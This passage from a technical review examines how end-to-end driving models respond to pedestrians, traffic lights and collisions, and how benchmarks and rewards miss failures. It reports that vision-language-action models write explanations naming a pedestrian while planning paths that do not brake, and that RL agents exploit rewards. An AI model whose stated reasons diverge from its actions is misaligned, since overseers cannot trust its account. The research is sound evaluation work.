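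This correct stop scores less than 0.3 for hazard sensitivity under the printed formulas and does not count as genuine avoidance, although the equivalent stop from 4 metres per second scores about 0.75 and does count. The 1.9% figure may therefore leave out some correct stops. The scaling results, including the −0.28 for DiffusionDrive reported in the first section, are also less reliable, because a perfect driver could score lower in the more urgent scene.

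The main finding holds despite this problem. In the example, stopping shortens the planned path from 20 metres to 8, whereas the models' median planned distance hardly changed. The collision rates don't depend on average clearance, and at 8 metres per second they differed by at most 3.9 percentage points between the images with and without the pedestrian.

### Safe because the plan is short

DiffusionDrive plans to travel about half the distance the human drove. If the human would cover 16 metres in the next 2.5 seconds, DiffusionDrive's plan covers 8, so it doesn't reach a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, whether or not it has detected her. At 8 metres per second, its collision rate is 7.6% when it can see the pedestrian and 9.2% when it can't, so most of its safety doesn't depend on seeing her. Yang and colleagues advise repeating the hazard test after any further training that lengthens the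 agent's plans.

SimLingo plans paths more than twice as long as the human's and collides most often. But path length doesn't fully explain the collisions, because AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 both plan about as far as the human, and AutoVLA collides almost three times as often as Alpamayo 1.5.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a more extreme case of safety without a reaction. They built 3D reconstructions of nuScenes scenes and inserted a vehicle with a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. Each scene has a control with the same vehicle but no pedestrian. Their version of a planner called LAW avoided collisions at 96.7% of the points they checked. It also braked unnecessarily in every control, where it scored 0.113 out of 1 for forward progress. When its plans controlled the car, the car hit no pedestrians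 but never got past one.

After five rounds of further training, LAW avoided collisions at only 79.1% of those points, but it almost never braked unnecessarily and its progress score rose to 0.872. Collision avoidance alone would suggest that it had become worse. The team also retrained another model, ReCogDrive, without the pedestrian-free scenes. Its collision-free rate rose from 75.1% to 94.4% because it had learned to brake indiscriminately.

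### The night edit

Changing the scene to night moved every model's plan two to four times as far as removing the pedestrian did. In the dark, DiffusionDrive planned to drive 37% faster, SimLingo 16% and LTF 12%, and their paths passed 0.24 to 0.47 metres closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only one of the six models that also uses LiDAR (laser range measurements), planned to drive 8% slower and stayed farther from the pedestrian.

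The lighting ratio does not directly measure whether a model ignores people. The night edit changes the whole image, while removing a pedestrian changes only a small patch. Many frames also call for no reaction, so $F$ would be small there even for a perfect driver. A careful driver may well slow down at night, so the edit isn't entirely irrelevant. Speeding up in response to it is much harder to justify, especially with someone near the road.

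### Whether the verdicts hold in another city

People drive on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Before calculating any Singapore results, Yang and colleagues wrote down seven predictions based on the Boston frames. The test covers five models because NVIDIA released Alpamayo 1.5 after the team had registered the predictions for its predecessor.

Four predictions held:

- The night edit moved every model's plan further than removing the pedestrian did.
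- The order of the models by exposure stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.90.
- The order by specificity reached a correlation of 0.60, exactly the threshold, and SimLingo was again lowest.
- SimLingo again collided most, at nearly the same rate with and without the pedestrian in view.

A random ordering of five models would meet the specificity prediction about 9% of the time, so that success is modest evidence.

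Three predictions failed. The team expected hazard sensitivity to stay clearly below 0.15, but the confidence intervals for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 extended to 0.18 and 0.20. They also expected more than 70% of the individual values to stay within their Boston intervals, but only 60% did. The result for the directions in which the two edits moved the plans was the opposite of what the team had predicted, and they stopped using that measure. A small test in one city can show which model plans furthest or is least steady, but its exact values may not apply in another city.

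The number of frames needed varies widely. The team estimated it by repeatedly drawing smaller samples from the 170 frames that all six models share.

| Verdict | Frames needed |
|---|---|
| The night edit outweighs the pedestrian, for every model | 14 |
| Planned distance differs from the human's, for the four models where the gap is large | 51 |
| Order of the models by exposure | about 10 |
| Order of the models by specificity | about 40 |
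| Hazard sensitivity differs from zero | 57 to 1,326, depending on the model |

Measuring hazard sensitivity takes many frames because only those that call for a reaction count towards it. For four models, the estimated number of frames needed exceeds the 170 available, so that estimate is an extrapolation.

Ordinary benchmark scores did little to predict how the models behaved near pedestrians. AutoVLA had the best NAVSIM score of the six models over 783 Singapore scenes but came fifth on the 246 with a pedestrian near the path. The team also checked which Boston measure best predicted how often each model would keep at least 1.5 seconds away from pedestrians on the NAVSIM scenes. Specificity did best, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but a count of collisions with pedestrians on the nuScenes frames reached 0.81 without editing the frames. The edits therefore add little to ranking the models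 and are more useful for finding out why a model ranks where it does.

### Adding a pedestrian instead

Some models may have reacted weakly because the images were unfamiliar. SimLingo was trained in a simulator, and the nuScenes cameras only approximately matched the views that AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 take as input. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by testing models on scenes from their own training datasets. It also reversed the edit by adding a pedestrian or a stationary car to real images, at the point the recorded car would reach 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The object appears in every camera view and every earlier frame, and a detection program found it in 99.3% of the front-camera images.

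The experiment covered AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, two versions of Alpamayo, and two models built on video generators, DriveWAM and SimWAM. For each scene, it measured how much the share of safe plans rose when the inserted object appeared in the model's input. With a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead, the four models trained on NAVSIM gained between 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points. AutoVLA gained 0.96 points, so unfamiliar images alone don't explain its weak response in the removal test.

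Familiar input made a large difference for Alpamayo 1.5. It gained 17.6 points on NAVSIM scenes, where it had fewer cameras and a lower frame rate than in training, but 35.7 points on scenes from NVIDIA's own dataset. The near-zero hazard sensitivity that Yang and colleagues found may therefore understate what it can do with the right sensors. Even on NVIDIA's data, 62% of its plans were unsafe. Excluding scenes in which even full braking could not prevent a collision barely changed the results.

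### Detecting a pedestrian without braking

The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before planning a path. When Theodoridis and colleagues inserted a pedestrian, the explanation changed in the vast majority of cases to an instruction to slow down or stop that named the pedestrian. Most of the planned paths still did not include enough braking to avoid her, so the models usually showed recognition without an adequate response, in the terms of the first section.

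DiffusionDrive, which writes no text, shows a similar gap. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* reports that DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions in NeuroNCAP, a photorealistic crash test. That figure is not limited to pedestrians.

An agent's stated reason is weak evidence that it will act on that reason. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, erased the object that a model had named as its reason for a manoeuvre. The model then never wrote as if the object were still there, but its new path did not always match its new explanation. They also compared the direction each model stated with the path it planned. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only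 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, because a car that swerves slightly right on a road bending left still ends up on the left.

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SimLingo in CARLA with and without its written commentary. The commentary improved its driving on 14.5% of the routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

Training may contribute to the gap. Theodoridis and colleagues tested ReCogDrive at three stages of training, on scenes with the car travelling below 20 km/h. Its NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while its gain from seeing a standing pedestrian 2 seconds ahead fell from 5.0 percentage points to 1.4 and then 0.6. The first drop may partly reflect a change in the part of the network that outputs the path. The second drop came after training that used the benchmark score as the reward, on data with few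 emergencies.

The team then trained only the part of ReCogDrive's second-stage version that outputs the path, using edited scenes in which the correct plan was to brake. They mixed in scenes with the same objects beside the road so that the model couldn't learn to brake for anything that looked pasted in. After 276 training steps, its average gain from seeing an inserted object rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, while its NAVSIM score fell from 86.2 to 86.0. It also braked for animals, which it had not seen in this training. The rest of the network had not changed, so it probably already contained the information that something was in the way.

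### Unfamiliar pedestrians in a closed loop

The removal and insertion results above are open-loop, so they don't count braking that would have come one planning step later. In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) test seven learned models in CARLA, where each model drives the car and can correct itself. Their benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes, 219 metres long on average. One route in each pair presents either a situation familiar from standard CARLA or ordinary driving. The other has the same location and traffic but adds or changes something, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. The benchmark includes 17 types of unfamiliar scenario.

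*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses the same benchmark and explains its two scores. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The success rate is the share of routes completed without a collision, a traffic violation, a timeout or most other infractions.

Success fell for all seven models, from an average of 63% on the familiar routes to 48% on the unfamiliar ones. The paper's headline figure of 22.8% is the average of the models' relative drops. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of the unfamiliar routes, so they are solvable.

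The table covers the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes. It gives the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate on the unfamiliar routes, with the relative change from the familiar routes in brackets. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator instead of sensor data.

| What the scenario requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
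| Ignoring something harmless | 82.3 (+4.1%) | 86.8 (−5.9%) | 93.7 (−2.2%) | 82.9 (−13.7%) |
| Slowing or stopping for something that looks unfamiliar | 70.9 (−5.6%) | 71.1 (−9.0%) | 77.0 (−7.8%) | 86.6 (−6.2%) |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | 40.8 (−27.1%) | 45.9 (−32.2%) | 40.4 (−30.6%) | 36.2 (−44.4%) |
| Behaving in an unfamiliar way | 42.6 (−46.6%) | 31.2 (−64.2%) | 47.2 (−43.9%) | 36.7 (−59.7%) |

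The models can respond to people and animals in the road. Scores fell only slightly in the second row, which includes scenes where an animal replaces a crossing pedestrian. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted correctly more often to upright animals with visible legs, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles. The top row includes scenes with crowds standing on the pavement, where the correct response is to keep driving.

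The models did far worse with people walking along the lane ahead of the car. The car has to follow them slowly or overtake safely, but the models often came too close and hit pedestrians who paused. SimLingo collided in 87% of these cases, and its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7. It did slow down, but its text often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

SimLingo learned to drive in CARLA, so unfamiliar camera images can't explain this failure as they might in the removal test. Better detection would not be enough either, since PlanT 2.0 is given the position of everything and still had the largest average drop of the seven. The 87% drop combines the difficulty of dealing with people in the road and the unfamiliarity of their walking along it, because the matching familiar route has no pedestrians. A third route with an ordinary crossing pedestrian at the same spot would help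 separate the two.

Pedestrians cause failures in photorealistic simulations as well. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) added dangerous pedestrians to reconstructed scenes and tested seven models. Their average overall score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The cars still kept to the drivable area, and the decline came mainly from collisions, close calls and unfinished routes.

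Luo and colleagues found that training can improve a model's plans near pedestrians but make its driving worse. Five rounds of open-loop training raised the collision-free rate of AutoVLA's plans from 26.1% to 57.9%. But when its plans controlled the car, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9% of runs, up from 35.6% before the training. Two more rounds, this time in a closed loop, lowered that rate to 12.3%.

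ReCogDrive also drove a full-size car on a closed track, where a dummy emerged from behind an obstacle. The original version passed safely in 1 of 5 trials and the version with open-loop training in 4 of 5. Much of the improvement came before the dummy was visible. The retrained version had a median speed of 2.9 metres per second when the dummy emerged, compared with 4.0 for the original, and so had 3.6 seconds left instead of 1.9. Slowing down near a place where someone might be hidden is good driving, but it isn't a reaction to a pedestrian. With five trials each, the difference between the two versions could also be due to chance.

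## Does the agent use traffic lights and other vehicles, or a shortcut?

A driving agent may stop at most red lights without using the lights at all, because the car ahead usually stops and the agent copies it. When the same agent reaches the junction first, it has no car to copy and may drive through the red light.

An agent may use the car ahead as a *shortcut*, a cue that goes with the right action in the training data but is not the reason for it. Other possible shortcuts are the agent's own deceleration, the traffic crossing in front of it, and its location. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that their agent was aware of traffic lights because lights appeared in its low-return samples. But traffic lights stand at junctions, where other cars are a danger, so the samples may have included lights only because they included junctions.

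### Separating the light from the car ahead

A tester can separate the effects of the traffic light and the car ahead by varying them independently. In a simulator, the agent approaches the same junction with the light red or green and the car ahead stopping or absent, which gives four combinations. Ordinary traffic mostly supplies two of them. The following invented numbers show how 1,000 recorded approaches might divide among the four.

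| | Car ahead stopping | No car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | 300 | 80 |
| Green light | 20 | 600 |

The agent should drive on in the 600 cases at the bottom right and brake in the other 400. An agent that ignores the light and copies the car ahead is right in 92% of cases, but it runs every red light that it reaches first. An agent that reads the light but ignores the car ahead is right in 98%, but it drives into every car that stops at a green light.

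Testing all four conditions the same number of times reveals both agents' shortcuts. The next table, also with invented numbers, gives the percentage of runs in which each agent brakes.

| What the agent relies on | Red, car stopping | Red, no car | Green, car stopping | Green, no car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and car ahead | 99 | 97 | 98 | 2 |
| Car ahead only | 98 | 3 | 97 | 2 |
| Light only | 97 | 96 | 4 | 3 |
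| Being at a junction | 95 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Its own motion (test starts at steady speed) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first four agents behave the same at a red light when the car ahead is stopping, so other scenes are needed to tell them apart. The agent that only copies other cars will run a red light on an empty road. The agent that ignores other cars will fail to brake when the car ahead stops at a green light. The agent that brakes at every junction will brake even when the light is green and the road is clear.

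The agent in the last row continues whatever the car is already doing. If the car were braking when the test began, this agent would brake in all four conditions and look like the agent in the row above. Every run should therefore start at the same steady speed, with enough room to stop comfortably (gentle braking at 2 m/s² from 8 m/s takes 16 metres). The crossing traffic should also be the same in all four conditions, because the agent could infer that its light is red from cars crossing the junction. The tester should record where the agent stops, since an agent that reads only the light may aim for the stop line and hit a car waiting there.

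The test needs few runs because the differences between these agents are large. If an agent brakes in none of 20 independent runs at a red light with no car ahead, its true braking rate there is below 14% with 95% confidence. A tester with only recorded images could recolour the light and erase the car ahead, much as Yang, Huang and colleagues erased pedestrians. But the recorded speed and earlier frames would still show the human driver braking, and the agent could use those instead.

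### Causal confusion

Researchers described this problem well before the current driving models. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard lamp lights up when the driver brakes. A network that is trained to imitate the driver and can see the lamp easily learns to brake when the lamp is on. This rule fits the recordings very well because a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. But the lamp is an effect of braking, so when the network drives by itself, the lamp stays off until something else makes the car brake. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn from the road instead, and it drives better even though it has less information.

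De Haan and colleagues call this mistake *causal confusion*. More recordings of the same kind don't correct it, because the lamp and the braking occur together in all of them. To fix it, they train a policy that can work with different subsets of its inputs, then find the right subset by letting the policy act or by asking an expert.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, Santana and colleagues, 2019) reports a related failure in CARLA. Imitation-trained cars sometimes stopped and never set off again, which the paper calls the inertia problem. Suppose a human driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the car records ten frames a second. The driver stays put in 299 of the 300 frames and sets off in one. A network that has learned to stay still whenever the car is stationary is right in 99.7% of these frames without using the light, but it fails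 to set off when the light turns green. *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same symptom as a recurring fault of imitation-trained driving models.

The car's own motion was also a shortcut to high benchmark scores. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) reports that in 2023 a network called AD-MLP was competitive on nuScenes without a camera, using the car's speed, navigation command and recent path. Ego-MLP did the same in 2024 without the recent path. On nuPlan, another collection of recorded drives, a planner called PDM-Open earned a high open-loop score by following the centre of its lane and largely ignoring other road users. NAVSIM's developers responded by removing scenes that a car could handle at constant speed and by scoring plans with a short simulation instead of their distance from the human driver's path.

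### Planning without seeing the traffic

Löwens and colleagues tested whether the newer benchmarks require a planner to see current traffic. They took DrivoR, which plans from camera images, and replaced its current images with stored image features from up to ten other drives within 20 metres of the same spot. Most of these drives took place weeks earlier or later. The stored features contain the road layout, the crosswalks and some indication of how busy the place usually is, but not the current colour of the light or the positions of the cars. The team then retrained the planner to use these features, the car's current speed and a navigation command. On NAVSIM, the planner also received the car's acceleration.

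The table compares this planner with the original and with a version that has neither cameras nor memories. Bench2Drive consists of 220 closed-loop routes in CARLA, and RealEngine and HUGSIM are photorealistic closed-loop simulators. All scores are out of 100, but they measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Cameras | Memories | Own motion and command only |
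|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM, second version | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, nuScenes routes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, recorded traffic | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

The planner had no input showing the current traffic light or current cars, but it kept 97% of the camera version's score on NAVSIM v1 and 96% on v2. Its score of 91.1 is also slightly higher than the published scores of ReCogDrive (90.8) and AutoVLA (89.1), which do get the traffic as input.

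Löwens and colleagues found that in most scenes where the planner stopped at a red light or before a crosswalk, the car was already braking when the test began. Each four-second NAVSIM plan starts from the human driver's speed and acceleration, so a planner can often infer from these that the human was about to stop. The remembered crosswalk or junction is then a further cue to keep braking. The planner also drove more slowly in places that are usually busy. A slower car covers less ground in four seconds, so it meets fewer other cars.

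Bench2Drive removes the first of these advantages because every route starts from a standstill. On its 45 routes with signals or other traffic control at junctions, the planner with memories ran more red lights than the camera version and scored 29.5, compared with 62.7. On the 98 scenes in NAVSIM's second version with a red light on the route, the planner with memories scored 49.9 and the camera version scored 50.3.

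Closed-loop testing alone doesn't guarantee a large gap between the two planners. HUGSIM's scenarios can last almost a minute, yet the planners scored within about 4 points of each other. Löwens and colleagues suggest this is because the 87 scenarios come from just 12 mostly straight routes. Adding road users that weren't in the recordings revealed more. In RealEngine, the planner with memories did worse than the one without when these road users were added, though with 21 such tests the exact scores are uncertain.

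These results are evidence about the benchmarks rather than about DrivoR. A planner with cameras may read every traffic light and gain almost nothing on NAVSIM, so its score can't show whether it reads them. To find out what DrivoR uses, a tester would have to change the traffic light in its images. To check whether the camera version had memorised the test locations, the team removed Pittsburgh from its training data. Its score on Pittsburgh scenes rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

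### Benchmarks that don't count red lights

Running a red light doesn't directly lower a planner's score on NAVSIM's first version. The second version multiplies the score by traffic-light compliance, but compliance hardly differs between planners. A planner that holds its speed complies in 99.3% of cases in the first stage and 98.1% in the second. DrivoR gets 99.8% and 98.3% with cameras, and 100% and 99.3% with neither cameras nor memories.

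In the first stage, 99.3% compliance means about 3 violations in 450 scenes, although 98 of them have a red light on the route. In nearly all of those 98 scenes, the car was presumably already stopped, moving very slowly, or too far from the stop line to reach it in four seconds. The compliance figure therefore includes very few cases in which a planner had to decide to stop.

Hao He, Chengcheng Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *DriveZero* that nuPlan's closed-loop score doesn't count red-light violations either. Their system, built at the carmaker Xiaomi EV, is trained in two stages. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic based on nuPlan recordings. It receives the map, the other road users and the state of each traffic light as data, not images. A second network, which uses only cameras, then learns to reproduce the teacher's paths.

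The team ran two traffic-light experiments on policies of the teacher's type, in a smaller training setup. The first compared a policy that received the state of the lights with one that didn't. The second added a reward for obeying red lights to a policy that already received their state. The table gives the nuPlan scores on three sets of test scenes. The first score in each pair comes from tests where other road users replay their recorded paths, and the second from tests where vehicles react to the agent.

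| Policy | Val14 | Test14-hard | Test14-random | Red-light violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: lights hidden | 93.35 / 93.19 | 86.49 / 85.41 | 93.48 / 92.24 | not given |
| First experiment: lights shown | 94.76 / 93.62 | 88.35 / 85.70 | 95.21 / 93.89 | not given |
| Second experiment: lights shown | 94.29 / 93.19 | 84.85 / 85.65 | 93.79 / 93.09 | 3.88% |
| Second experiment: lights shown and rewarded | 93.08 / 91.35 | 81.71 / 82.96 | 92.36 / 91.79 | 2.03% |

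Showing the policy the lights raised all six scores, by 0.29 to 1.86 points, although neither its reward nor the benchmark counted traffic-light violations. A red light predicts crossing traffic and the reward penalises collisions, so the policy probably uses the light to predict where other cars will be. If so, it would have little incentive to wait at a red light when it detects that the junction is empty. A tester could check this by repeating the two red-light conditions of the four-cell test with and without crossing traffic.

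In scenes where the human driver obeyed the light, adding the reward cut the violation rate from 3.88% to 2.03%. It also lowered all six nuPlan benchmark scores, by 1.21 to 3.14 points. A developer who chose between the two policies by those scores would therefore pick the one that runs more red lights.

*DriveZero* points out that the score gives no credit for the better compliance. This explains why the scores did not rise, but not why they fell. The agent may have become too hesitant, or the new reward may have competed with the others. Chance may also have contributed. The two policies that saw the lights but had no reward for obeying them came from different experiments, and their scores differ by up to 3.5 points, though the paper describes the setup as the same. That difference is larger than any drop after the reward was added. The six scores also all come from one pair of policies,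 so they are not independent confirmations.

In the main results of *DriveZero*, the camera network learned from a teacher that received no reward for obeying traffic lights. Trained with additional simulated scenes, the network scored 95.3 on the first version of NAVSIM, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Neither that score nor the teacher's nuPlan score shows how often the system runs a red light.

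### Teaching a model about the light

Sudhakar and colleagues tried to improve behaviour at traffic lights directly. They started with a vision-language-action model that plans a path from half a second of front-camera images, the car's motion over the past 1.6 seconds, a map and a route. They left the part that outputs the path unchanged and changed the training in two ways.

The first gives more weight to rare manoeuvres. Hard braking occurs in only about 1.5% of their frames and setting off from rest in about 2.8%, so an average over all frames hardly reflects them. The new method gives each frame a weight between 1 and 15 based on what the human driver did next. For example, braking harder than 3 m/s² or setting off from a standstill raises the weight. If 2 frames in a batch of 100 have a weight of 15 and the rest have a weight of 1, those 2 frames' share of the total weight rises from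 2% to 23%. The method then rescales the weights to average 1, which keeps the overall size of the training signal the same.

The second change adds three tokens, the units in which a language model processes its input. One is trained to indicate whether a relevant traffic light is present and whether it is red or green. The other two are trained to indicate the position and direction of the stop line. The training labels come from the car's existing perception software, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The part of the model that plans the path can use these tokens but is not required to.

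The team tested the model in an open loop on recorded frames with a relevant light or stop line. They counted an overshoot if the planned path crossed the stop line at a red light while the human driver stayed behind it. They counted a false stop if the planned speed fell below 1 metre per second at a green light while the human drove on. They also measured the difference between the planned and human speeds at the stop line.

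| Measure | Original model | With tokens | With tokens and weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoots at red | 7.3% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| False stops at green | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.9% |
| Speed error at the stop line | 0.816 m/s | 0.773 m/s | 0.712 m/s |

The full method prevents about 5 overshoots per 1,000 red-light cases and causes about 7 extra false stops per 1,000 green-light cases. A model that had become better at telling red from green should make both errors less often. This result could also come from a model that has become more reluctant to enter junctions, and Sudhakar and colleagues describe it as a conservative bias. They give no uncertainty intervals, so the small drop in overshoots may be partly due to chance.

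Other results also suggest a general improvement rather than better use of lights. At three seconds, the average distance between the planned path and the human's path shrank by about 10%, both in frames with a light or stop line and in frames without one. The tokens were accurate, agreeing with the perception software on the colour of the light in 93.7% of cases, but this agreement does not show that the plan depends on them. The Alpamayo models had a similar gap between their written explanations and their braking.

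The test doesn't rule out the shortcuts either. In the original model, 93% of plans stayed behind the line at red, but in an unknown share of these cases the car was already braking or stopped, or another car was waiting in front. The team could sort the existing frames by these conditions and measure the overshoot rate when the car is first in line and still moving at a steady speed, which would be much more informative than the average. To test whether the light itself affects the plan, they would also have to change its colour in the images.

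### Collisions with other vehicles

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that copying the car ahead helped their driving policy avoid hitting it but was of little use against traffic from the side. The policy came third in a driving challenge run by the chipmaker NVIDIA. They built it from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that keeps its lane and follows the car ahead but can't turn at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed real scenes.

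This training did little even to help the car avoid the vehicle ahead, because it corrected the car's steering and never taught it to slow down. A hand-written rule limits the car's speed according to the original model's estimate of where the vehicle ahead is. Without the rule, the number of scenes with an at-fault front collision rose from 15 to 76 out of 433. Some of this increase may have occurred because removing the rule also makes the car drive at speeds that were unusual in its training.

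With the rule in place, the team tested three copies of the policy, trained with different random seeds, on the same 433 scenes. The copies had 44 at-fault front collisions in these 1,299 runs, a rate of 3.4%.

| Manoeuvre | Front collisions | Most frequent type |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 10 | 9 with crossing or oncoming traffic |
| Stopping at or starting from a stop line | 12 | 8 with crossing traffic |
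| Right turn | 12 | 7 with standing vehicles |
| Other | 10 | no breakdown given |

At least 17 of the 44 collisions involved crossing or oncoming traffic, where a rule about the vehicle ahead is little help. The policy also tended to go too early. In 31 of the 35 collisions where the human driver's timing is known, it was ahead of the human, typically by 2 seconds. Gao and colleagues suspect that a minimum speed when driving and a training rule that keeps the car from falling behind the human's pace contributed, but they did not test either one separately. So the policy may have missed the other vehicles, or detected them and gone anyway.

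The challenge's scorer does not check traffic lights, so a policy that runs a red light loses points only if it hits something or leaves its route. The 44 collisions therefore exclude any red-light violations that didn't lead to a collision. In some of the 12 collisions at stop lines, the car may have run a red light, and in others it may have misjudged a gap at a stop sign. The scorer does not distinguish between these cases, and setting off 2 seconds early would be consistent with either.

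The scorer also can't show how other drivers would have responded, because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements whatever the policy does. A real driver might have braked and prevented some of the 44 collisions. Replay can also penalise correct behaviour. If the policy stops for a red light and then sets off slightly late, the car behind it starts at its recorded time and runs into it. Gao and colleagues made the car stop exactly where the human had, for exactly as long, and found no measurable improvement in the score. Developers who train for this score therefore have little incentive to teach the policy to wait at a red light.

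## Does the agent grasp how bad a collision is?

A driving agent can judge the chance of a collision well and still treat every collision as equally bad. Rupprecht and colleagues concluded that their agent had not understood how serious it is to hit people, but their test could not separate the harm of a collision from its likelihood.

### What one penalty for every collision implies

Suppose an agent is approaching something at the roadside that may end up in its path. Slowing down would delay it by 3 seconds, and each second is worth 0.1 points, so keeping its speed gains 0.3 points. Any collision loses 10 points. If $p$ is the chance of a collision, the agent does better by driving on when $10p < 0.3$, which means $p$ is below 3%. A penalty of 100 points lowers this limit to 0.3%.

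The calculation is the same whatever is at the roadside. A 3% risk of hitting a traffic cone may be acceptable to save three seconds, but a 3% risk of hitting a child is not. The developer needs a separate penalty for each, because raising a single penalty to protect the child makes the agent too cautious around cones. At 100,000 points, the limit is 0.0003%, which is far more suitable for a child, but the agent then also has to slow down for a cone that has a one in 100,000 chance of blowing into the road.

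In many simulators, a collision also ends the drive, so the agent loses the points it would have earned afterwards. With a penalty of 10 points and a minute left to drive, the agent loses 16 points in total if it collides, and the limit falls to 1.9%. With five seconds left, the limit is 2.9%. The agent therefore gains from taking more risks towards the end of a trip, but its limit is still the same for hitting a child as for hitting a cone.

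### Where an agent could learn about harm

A term in the reward is the most direct source of any grasp the agent has of how bad a collision is. A benchmark's list of penalties is another source if developers train the agent for the benchmark score or use that score to choose between versions.

An agent that learns by imitation has only recordings of human driving, which contain almost no collisions. It may still pick up some caution, because people leave more room for a cyclist than for a bollard. But the extra room reflects both the greater harm of hitting a cyclist and the higher chance of it, since a cyclist may swerve, and the recordings don't separate the two. They also contain few examples of what to do when a collision is unavoidable and the driver can only make it less severe.

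A vision-language model, trained on images and text, might supply some of the missing knowledge. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) uses such models in reinforcement learning and includes an experiment with no penalty for collisions, so any avoidance has to come from the rest of the reward. Collisions with vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, occurred in 27.3% of the most recent 100 training episodes, the lowest rate among the methods compared. A competing reward produced the lowest rate of vehicle collisions, at 17.0%, so neither method was safest for both kinds of collision.

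### Flaws in published rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied the rewards in ten of them in detail. They propose eight checks for a reward. One compares a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost everyone would rather leave the car parked. The team could estimate the points for both cases under nine of the ten rewards, and seven gave more points to the crash. (One of the seven was for a racing game.)

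This is usually because points for progress outweigh the collision penalty. In the reward from the original CARLA paper, each metre of progress adds 1 point, while total damage to the car subtracts 0.00002 points. A car that crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route scores about 501, while a parked car scores 0.

For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues calculated how often the car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of them, by Isele and colleagues (2018), is for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for getting across, subtracts 10 for a collision and subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful crossing in 4 seconds earns 0.8 points, a crash halfway earns −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit earns −1. If $q$ is the chance of success, crossing and waiting are equally good when

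$$-1 = 0.8q - 10.1(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 0.835$. Crossing is therefore worthwhile even if one attempt in six ends in a crash.

The other reward comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, and tolerates about one collision per kilometre. The team roughly estimates that a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States drives about 2,000 times as far between crashes. These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and trip lengths, but the gap is too large for other reasonable assumptions to close.

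None of the ten rewards had a larger penalty for hitting a pedestrian than for hitting a car. Liang and colleagues (2018) subtracted 100 points for either and 50 for anything else, such as a tree or a pole. Their agent earned 60 points every tenth of a second for driving at 60 km/h, so the penalty for hitting a person was less than it earned in a fifth of a second at that speed. Crashing also ended the drive, which lost the agent far more points than the penalty did, whether it hit a person or a pole.

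One argument for keeping collision penalties low is that an agent crashes often when it has barely started to learn, so a heavy penalty may teach it never to set off. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with an agent that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. They also suggest splitting the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other objects, and repair costs for the car.

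### Which flaws remain in newer rewards

Developers still reward habits that usually go with good driving, as well as the outcomes they want. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for leaving the lane centre among the most common terms in CARLA rewards, along with collision penalties and speed control. Agents can exploit such terms. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained with a popular reward called Roach sometimes waited at green lights. The agents got points for standing still at red lights, and CARLA's lights are red most of the time, so they scored more by waiting for the next red.

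Jaeger and colleagues replaced this reward with one based on progress. An agent can earn at most 100 points, one for each percent of the route, so it can't collect points forever by standing still. A collision ends the drive and also deducts 1 point, whether the car hits a person or a wall. Running a red light has the same consequences.

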